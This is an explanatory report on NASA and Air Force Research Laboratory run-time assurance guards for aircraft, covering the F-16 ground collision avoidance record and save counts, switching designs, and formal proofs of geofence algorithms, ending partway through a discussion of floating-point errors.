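# NASA and Air Force Research Laboratory run-time assurance programs for autonomous aircraft

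## How a guard around an autopilot works, and who built which

Run-time assurance is a way to keep an aircraft safe while software that nobody has fully verified flies it. A small trusted system, the guard, runs beside the autopilot, checks many times a second whether the aircraft is about to break a safety limit, and takes control if it is. The limit may be the ground, a minimum altitude, or a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must stay inside or outside). The unverified function, which produces the commands when the guard is not in control, can be an autopilot, a route planner, a neural network or a human pilot. NASA and the US Air Force have built such guards since the 1980s, first for fighter jets and later for small drones and light aircraft.

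### Certifying the guard instead of the autopilot

Aviation authorities want evidence about flight software before it flies. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, written for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) explain that the usual methods are impractical for advanced autopilots because they call for testing every state the software can reach. Software that adapts in flight or acts on sensor data has a nearly infinite number of states. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the same laboratory, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) give the civil threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

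In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) looked at small private aircraft, where loss of control causes over 40% of fatal accidents. They cite a joint steering committee's estimate that autopilots in the roughly 100,000 aircraft equipped for instrument flight would halve loss-of-control accidents at night or in poor visibility. But a simple two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. Cheaper autopilots existed, but they lacked the paperwork required for certification.

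They proposed holding the autopilot to a lower standard and putting the certification effort into a simpler monitor, switch and recovery system. If an autopilot failure could kill people, those parts of the guard must meet the highest design assurance level (the rigour that aviation standards require of a component, set by how bad its failure would be). The aircraft would then fly on software nobody has tested exhaustively. Hook and colleagues answer that certified software has not been tested exhaustively either, and still contains defects. That is true, but it shows only that the old method is imperfect. Justifying the new one requires evidence that the guard works.

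The guard is attractive because verifying it does not get harder as the autopilot grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat the verification when the autopilot changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a guard raises confidence in the whole aircraft but does not remove the need for some confidence in the autopilot.

### The parts, and one takeover

A guard has three main parts. The monitor checks whether a limit is about to be broken, the switching logic determines when control passes to the fallback and when it returns to the autopilot, and the fallback is the trusted action, such as a pull-up, a turn, a landing or cutting the motors. A guard also has to check its own inputs, for instance for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range. Hobbs and colleagues warn that with a failed inertial sensor, a ground-avoidance guard could roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

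To see the parts at work, take a small drone flying at 3 metres per second straight at a geofence 8 metres ahead. It can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its autopilot, for whatever reason, keeps commanding full acceleration. The fallback is full braking. Ten times a second the guard goes through a routine that Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm:

1. Read the drone's state and the autopilot's command.
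2. Compute the state a tenth of a second later if that command goes through.
3. From that predicted state, simulate the fallback until the drone stands still.
4. If the simulated path stays inside the fence, pass the command on unchanged. If it does not, send the braking command instead.

The guard passes every command for half a second. By then the drone is moving at 3.5 metres per second, is 6.375 metres from the fence and needs 6.125 metres to stop. Accelerating for another tenth of a second would leave 6.02 metres against a stopping distance of 6.48, so the guard brakes. If it keeps braking, the drone stops 25 centimetres short of the fence.

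The guard's design determines when the autopilot regains control. An unlatched guard returns control as soon as its check passes again. In this example, that happens after about 2.3 seconds of braking, when the drone has slowed to 1.2 metres per second. The autopilot, still commanding acceleration, then has control for a tenth of a second before the guard brakes again. Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering. A latched guard avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the drone stopping or a person looking at the problem and handing control back.

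The fallback can also be a human pilot. Hook and colleagues describe a first small-drone trial at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in which the team fed an autopilot deliberately unreliable position data. The monitor checked for implausible jumps between readings and gave the pilot control when it found one. It tripped several times on each flight, and at times it was unclear who was flying. After experimenting with delayed alerts, the team concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and aggressive warning. The trial was limited and did not establish how often such a handover would fail, but it does show that relying on a pilot to take over assumes the pilot is attentive as well as skilled.

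### The recoverable state

All of this rests on one condition. When the guard switches, the fallback must still be able to keep the aircraft within its limits. A state x from which it can is recoverable:

**x is recoverable if φ(t, x) ∈ C for every t ≥ 0**

Here C is the set of states that break no limit, and φ(t, x) is the state the aircraft reaches after flying the fallback for t seconds, starting from x. For the drone, the formula reduces to a stopping distance, so a state at distance d from the fence and speed v towards it is recoverable if d ≥ v²/2. At 8 metres and 5 metres per second, the drone has not yet broken a limit, but it will whatever the guard does, because it needs 12.5 metres to stop.

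Whether an aircraft can recover from a given state depends on both the aircraft and its fallback. A guard that can turn as well as brake may be able to recover from a state where braking alone would fail. Because no computer can simulate the fallback forever, designers usually check a limited period and require that it end somewhere the aircraft can stay indefinitely, such as a hover for a multirotor or a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the further ahead the guard has to predict, the more sensor noise and errors in the aircraft model distort the result.

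Late switching causes missed interventions, in which the guard fails to act, or acts too late, while the aircraft is in danger. Suppose the drone's brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the guard's decision. The drone keeps accelerating in the meantime, reaches 3.7 metres per second, and overshoots the fence by about 1.2 metres, even though the monitor detects the danger at the moment the simple rule prescribes. Clark and colleagues therefore build the delay into the rule. If T is the time between recognising the need to switch and completing the switch, the guard must switch as soon as the unverified function could take the aircraft into an unrecoverable state within T.

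Switching early causes the opposite error, a nuisance intervention, in which the guard takes over when the aircraft is not in danger. With a 3-metre buffer, the drone's guard brakes at the first check and the drone stops 3.5 metres from the fence, so an operator can never use it to inspect something 1 metre inside the boundary. A guard that allows for wind or for errors in its model also intervenes earlier, because it has to check a range of possible paths instead of one, and the range reaches the limit sooner than a single path would.

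A designer can reduce both errors with faster hardware, a better model or a stronger fallback. If those stay the same, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, and the right balance depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast fighter jets with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly any number of times as long as they never close on anyone. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the jet's system off.

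### Simplex, and the laboratory's own studies

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) sought to change a control system's software safely while it was running. Lui Sha, one of the group, generalised the approach in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). His design pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler high-assurance one and switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, wrote that the combination keeps the safety of the simple algorithm and gains the features of the complex one.

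The Air Force Research Laboratory took this up for aircraft. Clark and colleagues trace the term "run time assurance" to Barron Associates, an engineering firm, and Lockheed Martin, who were working on advanced flight control by 2002. Clark's team studied which algorithms can guarantee safe bounds, how to run them in flight, how to ensure the computation finishes in time, and whether model-based design could speed up the work. They found that no common framework yet existed for builders of autonomous vehicles to implement.

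In 2013 the laboratory began a project with Barron Associates on guards for every layer of control, from mission planning down to the inner loop that stabilises the aircraft. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes a three-year programme, funded by the laboratory with the same firm, that started from Simplex and added several recovery actions. With only one fallback, the advanced autopilot is allowed to fly only where that fallback works, and the gain in performance can be too small to justify the trouble. Laboratory researchers also tried formal verification, which means proving mathematically that an algorithm or model has a stated property. In *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control*, Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016) proved the useful but narrow result that a guarded controller for a small satellite never exceeds its actuator limits.

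These studies differ somewhat on how much a guard's designer must know about the autopilot. Hobbs and colleagues treat the guard as wholly independent of the autopilot's inner structure. Clark and colleagues say the switching rule needs a model of the advanced controller, or at least an abstraction of it, because otherwise the designer cannot tell where the aircraft could be after the delay T. Hook and colleagues report a similar lesson from the Barron project, that the safety case is stronger with some evidence that the autopilot works in part of the flight envelope. The two positions are compatible, because a guard designed for the worst command that the actuators allow needs no model of the autopilot, but such a guard will switch earlier.

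The laboratory's 2022 tutorial also distinguishes guards that switch between commands from guards that continuously adjust them. A switching guard, as in Simplex, sends either the autopilot's command or the fallback's. It is simple to analyse, and human operators tend to trust a manoeuvre they recognise. Its drawbacks are abrupt intervention, chattering and actuator wear. An adjusting guard solves a small optimisation problem at every instant. From the commands the actuators can produce, it picks the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to constraints that keep the aircraft in the safe set. Here u_des is the autopilot's command. For the drone, such a guard would allow less and less acceleration as the margin shrank.

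This method intervenes more smoothly than switching, but it needs derivatives of the safety constraints and usually more computing power. The laboratory's tutorial describes switching as closer to certification, and the first industry standard, ASTM F3269, followed that pattern. Blending is a design between the two, in which the guard gradually mixes in the fallback's command. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on the X-62, a modified F-16.

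### Who built which

The oldest line of work is automatic ground collision avoidance, which the Air Force and NASA developed together. Skoog's *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, a set of slides from NASA Armstrong, places four projects on a timeline from 1980 to 2015: two on the F-16, one on a small unmanned aircraft and one on the SR22, a light aircraft. The F-16 system entered Air Force service in the autumn of 2014.

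NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a geofence system that can end a drone's flight, and ICAROUS, which steers a drone around boundaries and other aircraft. NASA later ran tests in which software on a drone chose among contingency actions.

NASA Armstrong developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which coordinates several monitors, each for a single hazard. Some accounts mistakenly credit EVAA to the Air Force Research Laboratory. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, places its development in Armstrong's Traveler project. A shorter set of slides under the Traveler title, also by Skoog, lists the laboratory as a partner, along with Langley and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. At the time, the plan was to fly outside restricted airspace in early 2017 and, a year later, to fly part of a mission without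 a radio link or a safety pilot.

The X-62 flights are the most recent. Singletary and colleagues flew their guard with the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base from 9 to 20 September 2024. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, funded the work.

The evidence on these programs differs in kind, and so does the question it can settle.

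| Evidence | Where it comes from | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Service record | Ground collision avoidance on fighter jets | Does the guard save aircraft in emergencies that nobody staged? |
| Mathematical proof | NASA's geofence and traffic-avoidance software | Does the algorithm have the stated property in every case its model covers? |
| Staged flight | Safeguard, ICAROUS, automatic contingency choice | Do sensors, software and aircraft work together in situations the testers chose? |
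| Simulation, with some flights | EVAA | How does the guard cope with many hazards, including ones too dangerous to fly? |
| Flight with deliberate violations | X-62 | Can a pilot who is trying to break the limits get past the guard? |
| Certification analysis | Standards and regulators' requirements | What else would an authority need before relying on the guard? |

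## Service record of automatic ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the only one of these guards with a public count of lives saved in real emergencies. It flies on fighter jets, where the pilot is the unverified function. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when the pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of up and down in cloud, or stares at a target for too long. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The company's web page, *Auto GCAS*, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

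Most earlier systems on fighters only warned the pilot. Whitcomb, Swihart and colleagues argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that accident rates would not fall much further until a system could also fly the aircraft out of danger and then return control to the pilot. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who blacks out under high g is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. In those 27 seconds, a jet in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second drops more than 3 kilometres.

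### The sequence from sensing to hand-back

*Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a 2020 NASA briefing by Hook and Skoog, diagrams the system's functions. The software reads the jet's state and the air around it in enough detail to predict where the jet can go. It scans a stored map for relevant terrain and reduces that terrain to a simplified profile. It then predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery began now, and attaches an uncertainty to both the path and the profile. When the gap between them shrinks to a set minimum, the software runs an integrity check, commands the recovery, alerts the pilot and records the event.

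On the F-16, the system always recovers by rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. It switches to this recovery outright, unlike the blending guard later flown on the X-62, and the pilot can override it. The system returns control to the pilot once the jet is on a safe path, according to Cremedas's Air Force safety magazine article *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022).

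### Why the takeover comes so late

According to Hobbs and Li (2023) in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, the designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, words the second requirement as not impeding the pilot.

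*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA by a team that included former F-16 and F-35 Auto GCAS testers, distinguishes harm from interference. A takeover does harm if it creates a risk of collision where there was none, whereas a nuisance intervention only interferes, because the pilot doesn't need to do anything to stay safe.

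Because avoiding interference with the pilot ranks above preventing collisions, the system switches to its fallback as late as the fallback allows. Hobbs and Li write that it manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. Avoiding harm ranks first, so the system should not intervene when its data are unreliable, even though this leaves the jet unprotected.

A simplified example shows how late the takeover comes. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any particular jet. An aircraft dives at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. Rolling level takes 1.5 seconds and costs about 190 metres. In the 5 g pull that follows, gravity uses up roughly one of the five, which leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards. For speed V and dive angle γ, the height lost in the pull is

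**V²(1 − cos γ) / 4g ≈ 210 metres**

The system must take over about 400 metres above the terrain, plus a margin for errors in the map, the position and the aircraft model. Without a recovery, the jet would hit the ground 3.2 seconds later.

The threshold depends heavily on how hard the fallback can pull and how steep the dive is:

| Dive angle | Pull | Lowest takeover height, before any margin |
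|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5 g | 400 m |
| 30° | 3 g | 610 m |
| 30° | 2 g | 1,040 m |
| 60° | 5 g | 1,120 m |

In the 30-degree dive, a guard with a 5 g fallback would not intervene if the pilot planned to pull out at 800 metres. A guard limited to 2 g would have taken control 240 metres higher. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the test record that hard pulls let military jets get closer to the ground before the system acts, which limits nuisance interventions. Certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g, which makes the approach harder to adapt to light aircraft.

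The recovery in the example lasts just under 5 seconds. A pilot who blacked out shortly before it began may still be unconscious when it ends, so the guard must be ready to act again as soon as it returns control.

### What the roll-and-pull takes for granted

The roll-and-pull works only if several conditions hold.

The software must be able to move the control surfaces. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the laboratory began with fly-by-wire jets, whose flight controls already run through a computer, because it could add software to that computer and to parts of the avionics. Older F-16s have analogue flight controls and had to wait. Popular Science reported that more than 300 of them were expected to start getting the system in early 2022.

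The jet must also be flying fast enough to pull 5 g. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a wing can produce 5 g only above about 2.2 times its level-flight stalling speed. Below that, the pull is weaker than predicted unless the aircraft model accounts for this limit.

Wetsig explains in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. Both must be accurate, because a 30-metre error in the unsafe direction in either one reduces the safety margin by 30 metres. The F-22 carries a simpler version that does not depend on terrain data. It provides no protection until the pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as a fixed floor.

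Finally, the system relies on a roll and a pull being the right escape in every case. For a fighter with power to spare, it nearly always is. A heavy transport may be unable to climb over a ridge and have to turn instead. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) explored collision avoidance systems with several escape paths for heavy aircraft, and *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) developed the approach further. NASA also reused the ground-collision monitor on small drones and light aircraft.

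### Development flight tests

The United States and Sweden ran the first large tests together, with the F-16 and the Swedish JAS 39 in mind (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998, *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program*). In that version, the pilot chose a minimum height above the terrain, and the software compared the jet's predicted path with it. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the system could eliminate 95% of military ground-collision accidents. *F-16 Reference*, an online guide to the aircraft's versions, lists 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides.

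A second programme used a modified F-16D at Edwards Air Force Base from 2009 to October 2010. The aircraft made 103 flights and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in just over 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). For many of the recoveries, the crews re-created typical F-16 accidents.

To measure nuisance interventions, the crews flew low and watched for the system to take over unnecessarily. The last flight went from Edwards to Death Valley and through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer on board, said he could see dirt coming up off the desert floor and that there were "no nuisance activations".

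The test is sensible but short. The base's announcement gives no nuisance rate for the whole programme. Even with no false pull-ups in all 141 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every 47 hours, at the usual 95% confidence. Much of that time also went into deliberate dives, which provide little evidence about nuisance interventions. The 1,600 recoveries are stronger evidence about the fallback, and establish fairly well that the roll-and-pull works when the sensors are working properly and a test pilot sets up the dive.

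The US Navy later tested a related system for older F/A-18 Hornets, which adds automatic recovery to the jets' existing terrain warning. The Defense Post reports that one squadron made 32 flights to check the system's logic and its response to different dives, while another flew 16 missions over desert and mountains only to look for false warnings and recoveries. Both squadrons then flew 16 more flights at full performance, with hard manoeuvring and low-angle strafing runs. In all, they completed 177 test points.

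### Counting the saves

The argument for buying Auto GCAS was based on past accidents. Air Force Materiel Command reported that 87 F-16s and 69 people had been lost to controlled flight into terrain between 1979 and about 2010. The Air Force Research Laboratory aimed to cut such accidents by 98%. Air Combat Command credits the system's approval to a review by a researcher named Mapes, who calculated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft.

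The Air Force began fitting late-model F-16s in September 2014 and the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed gives a figure of more than 600 F-16s equipped. The public count of saves has grown as follows:

| Date of count | Aircraft | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 9 | Hook and Skoog |
| After July 2020 | 10 F-16s | 11 | Wetsig |
| November 2022 | 11 F-16s, 3 F-22s | 15 | Cremedas |
| November 2023 | 12 F-16s | 13 | Hobbs and Li |
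| August 2026 | 12 F-16s | 13 | Lockheed Martin |

Most of the differences between the counts come from what each source includes. A laboratory web page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots in 11 F-16s, and adding the three F-22 pilots gives the 15 people in Cremedas's article. The Aviationist cites a 2022 Air Force tally that already included the twelfth F-16. None of these counts includes an F-35.

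The F-16 figure has therefore not changed in almost four years, possibly because nobody has needed the system since or because nobody has updated the number. Lockheed's page is little help in telling which, since in August 2026 it still described the June 2019 fielding on the F-35 as a plan.

In May 2016, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and his F-16 headed for the ground. The system rolled the jet upright and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Lockheed has published the head-up display recording. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the student and his instructor later visited the squadron at Edwards that had tested the system. The squadron's commander recalled a similar accident in 2001 that killed one of its pilots and a photographer in a jet without the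 system.

### When a recovery counts as a save

To call an event a save is to claim that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Nobody can observe that, so investigators have to infer it, and on the F-22 they disagreed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the three incidents:

- **Gulf of Mexico, December 2016.** A disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet. He recovered the jet himself and bottomed out at 1,430 feet. The software never took control.
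- **Alaska, June 2020.** A pilot looking at a display in cloud rolled to 135 degrees, and the nose dropped. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 mph. The recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.
- **Pacific, March 2021.** A pilot lost sight of his opponent in a practice dogfight and dived while looking for him. The software took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the jet doing some 800 mph. It came within 1,730 feet of the water.

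The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves. Lockheed counts only the one in Alaska, and says it bases that count on an internal Defense Department analysis of the accident reports and pilot interviews. The company could not run its usual analysis because it had little data from the F-22's fixed-floor software. The Safety Center acknowledges that this version of the software leaves more room for interpretation.

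The 2016 case is the weakest evidence for automatic takeover. At that rate of descent, the pilot was about 10 seconds from the water and might have looked at his altimeter in that time. The alert helped, but a system that only gave warnings would have helped as much.

The F-16 saves are more credible because the system acts so late that the pilot would have had little time left to recover unaided. In the worked example, even a pilot who pulled 9 g instead of 5 would have to start the recovery less than a second after the system did to miss the ground, ignoring any safety margin. A system that took over at a high fixed altitude would leave the pilot much more time.

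A pilot's blackout does not always end in a crash. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), an article from Taiwan, describes a pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. The jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's radio calls woke him and he pulled out. If an automatic system set to intervene at 8,000 feet had recovered the jet, the incident would probably have been counted as a save, even though the pilot recovered without one.

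### What the count leaves out

None of the published counts of saves comes with the fitted fleet's flying hours, the number of nuisance interventions, or the number of fitted jets that hit the ground. Without these figures, nobody can compute a success rate or compare accident rates before and after 2014. The 87 earlier losses average nearly three a year, and the twelve saves since 2014 average about one. The difference may reflect a smaller fleet, fewer hours at low level, better training or unreported saves.

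The laboratory's page also states that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the laboratory, told Wetsig that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the later F-16s. The twelve saves are consistent with both claims but far too few to confirm either. Even if the system faced exactly twelve real emergencies and succeeded every time, a system that works only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. Ruling out a success rate below 98% to the same standard would take about 150 successes in a row.

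A tally of saves also omits cases where Auto GCAS was not working. On 6 May 2023 an F-16C from Kunsan crashed at Osan Air Base in South Korea, an accident that the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* examines. Eleven seconds after take-off the jet suffered a partial electrical failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that within 30 seconds it had lost both Auto GCAS and its inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot the jet's heading and where the horizon is. Investigators could not determine the cause of the electrical fault.

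The fault disabled the pilot's instruments and the collision avoidance system at the same time, when he most needed at least one of them. A collision avoidance system that draws power and position data from the aircraft is not independent of it, however thoroughly the system's logic has been verified.

Other F-16 accidents suggest that navigation faults are a recurring problem. In December 2023, another jet from Kunsan crashed off the Korean coast in bad weather after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed along with the backup. The pilot ejected safely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). In December 2020, a pilot in Michigan lost satellite data shortly after a night take-off, tried to realign his navigation system in flight, and then died when the jet crashed, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC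 releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. Neither account lists Auto GCAS as a cause. But a pilot without reliable instruments is more likely to become disoriented, and Auto GCAS needs the same kind of data to locate the ground. In the NOWnews article, a former F-16 instructor says of a fatal crash in January 2026 that the system, which Taiwan had not yet installed, could not have acted if the jet's mission computer had failed.

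In 2022, about a third of Air Force F-16s still lacked automatic ground collision avoidance, according to the Safety Center. The Navy had not installed it on its Super Hornets or on the Growler, their electronic-warfare variant, when a Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024 and killed two crew members, according to Aviation Week. The Marine Corps had already pushed for automatic recovery on its older Hornets after seeing it save F-16s, according to NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, from September 2026, reports that the Navy will begin fitting both types. The services evidently find the record persuasive, and it is good evidence for using the system to back up human fighter pilots, which is the decision they face.

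### Guarding a pilot and guarding an autopilot

This record may not fully apply to aircraft flown by software. Trained pilots rarely approach the limit by mistake, and they do so for a few familiar reasons, such as passing out, becoming disoriented or fixating on a target. The designers could study decades of accidents and fly the same profiles in tests. An unverified autopilot might approach the limit on every flight, or from a combination of speed and attitude that no pilot would choose.

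The pilot can also override the system if it pulls up for no reason. LeClair and colleagues treat a manual disconnect as a requirement for civil versions too, because a rare false activation could otherwise become dangerous. After a genuine recovery, control usually returns to a pilot who has been frightened and will fly carefully. A faulty autopilot would still have its fault when it regained control and might dive again, so a guard for software has more need of a latch to stop control from returning automatically.

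Pilots can switch the system off if it annoys them, so the designers had to make it intervene late so that pilots would keep it on. Mark Ruddell of the Air Force Safety Center told Cremedas that over 18 years he had watched pilots go from resisting the system to asking when their own aircraft would get it. A guard for an autopilot does not risk annoying a pilot, so it could act earlier, but that would restrict what the aircraft can do.

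### Other aircraft as the hazard

Collisions between aircraft are the second largest category of F-16 accidents. Wetsig puts them at about 24% of losses, or an average of one jet a year. The laboratory and Lockheed built an air-to-air counterpart, Auto ACAS, then combined it with the ground system in the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which has to avoid the ground and other aircraft in one manoeuvre.

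The laboratory flew Auto ICAS in 2017. Wetsig calls the programme successful and reports that it "demonstrated operational suitability". Price said its last-instant manoeuvres still left pilots free to train in close dogfights. Wetsig's article gives no counts of recoveries or nuisance interventions, so it provides much less evidence than the 2010 results for the ground system. The laboratory planned F-35 tests with the United Kingdom for summer 2022, and in November of that year Cremedas still described the combined system as the next step.

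The obstacle was the data link the jets need to continually exchange position, speed and altitude. The link used in the tests was unsuitable for service, and its replacement needs high data rates and encryption. The Defense Department projected that Auto ICAS on the F-16 and F-35 would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040. Lockheed's page gives a forecast of 34 aircraft and 25 pilots saved over 15 years by the air-to-air and combined systems. The two forecasts differ in scope, and neither is based on service experience.

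The data link between aircraft matters because another jet can turn at any moment, while the terrain is fixed and mapped. If the avoidance system has data on the other aircraft's movements, and both aircraft will break away in agreed directions, it can wait until the last instant to take over. Otherwise it must allow for every turn the other pilot might make, and in a dogfight it would have to take over almost at once.

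## What was mathematically proved about NASA's geofence and traffic-avoidance software

Unlike a service record, a mathematical proof about a guard's algorithm covers every case its definitions allow, including emergencies that have never happened. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center write such proofs for Safeguard and ICAROUS in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), which combines a language for mathematical definitions with a proof checker. A person defines the algorithm, states a theorem about it and guides the proof, and PVS rejects any step that does not follow.

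A geofence, the simplest example, is a polygon on the map with a minimum and maximum altitude, so the monitor has to determine whether a point lies inside the polygon. Testers can try a million points and still miss the one that fails. A theorem would instead state that, for every point and every polygon whose edges do not cross, the algorithm returns "outside" if and only if the point is outside. This would rule out both missed breaches and false alarms.

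### Two ways to check a fence

*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes two methods that Safeguard runs side by side. Ray casting draws a line from a point to infinity and counts the edges it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

The winding-number method follows the polygon's boundary and adds up how far it travels around the point. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues describe a version that divides the plane into four quadrants centred on the point. An edge that stays in one quadrant scores 0. An edge into the neighbouring quadrant scores 1 if it runs counterclockwise and −1 if it runs clockwise. An edge into the opposite quadrant scores 2 or −2, depending on which side of the point it passes. If the total is 0, the point is outside the polygon.

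Take a fence shaped like the front of a house, with corners A (0, 0), B (6, 0), C (6, 4), D (3, 6) and E (0, 4), and cast the rays straight up:

| Point | Edges the ray crosses | Scores for AB, BC, CD, DE, EA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | DE | 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 | inside |
| (2, −1) | AB, DE | −1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 0 | outside |
| (1, 4.5) | DE | 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 | inside |

Young and colleagues report that working in PVS exposed corner cases, including "problematic geometries", and made the algorithms more robust. The textbook corner case for ray casting is a ray through a vertex. From the point (3, 2), in the middle of the fence, the upward ray meets the roof at D, where CD and DE join. Counting both edges gives 2, which would wrongly put the point outside. *Simulation of simplicity*, a paper on such cases in geometric algorithms, explains that the odd-even rule needs special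 counting rules whenever the ray contains a vertex or a whole edge. A proof has to cover this case because the theorem applies to every point, whereas random testing can easily miss it because the point must lie exactly below a corner.

Narkawicz and Hagen, in *Algorithms for Collision Detection Between a Point and a Moving Polygon*, solve the problem by moving the vertex. Their algorithm first finds vertices on the ray or within a small buffer distance of it, and shifts each one sideways by twice the buffer. With a buffer of 0.01, D moves to (2.98, 6), so the ray crosses only CD and the count is 1.

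The algorithm was designed to keep aircraft out of storms, so it treats any point within the buffer of an edge as inside. This produces some false detections but fewer missed ones, which is the cautious choice for a storm or a stay-out zone. A stay-in fence needs the opposite rule, because the danger there is counting a drone as inside after it has left.

Narkawicz and Hagen's algorithm also checks whether an aircraft's whole straight path over the next few minutes comes within the buffer of any edge. A monitor that predicts the aircraft's position second by second can miss it briefly crossing a corner between checks. They proved several of the algorithm's functions correct in PVS, assuming the computer makes no rounding errors.

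Moscato and colleagues rely on a PVS proof that the winding-number method always agrees with a second point-in-polygon algorithm. They did not prove that the method matches a definition of "inside" that involves no algorithm. That could require formalising the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The agreement is still good evidence that the method is correct, because any mistake would have to occur in both algorithms for the same polygons and points.

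### From exact arithmetic to code

A proof about real numbers does not automatically hold for a program, because computers round. For the point (1, 4.5) in the table, the edge DE runs between opposite quadrants, and the algorithm chooses between 2 and −2 by the sign of a determinant. The determinant's absolute value is the edge's length times the point's distance from it. Here the determinant is −0.5, which is too far from zero for rounding to change its sign. If the point were very close to the edge, rounding could reverse the sign, which would change the total from 4 to 0 and the result from inside to outside.

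Moscato and colleagues found an error of this kind in another polygon, at a point about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ units from an edge, where exact arithmetic gives "outside" and the computer gives "inside". They also found a point well away from an edge where the computer got that edge's score wrong. Errors at different edges may always cancel out far from the boundary, but the team knew of no proof. This matters because PolyCARP, NASA's library of polygon algorithms, had assumed that rounding could make the result wrong only within a buffer around the fence.

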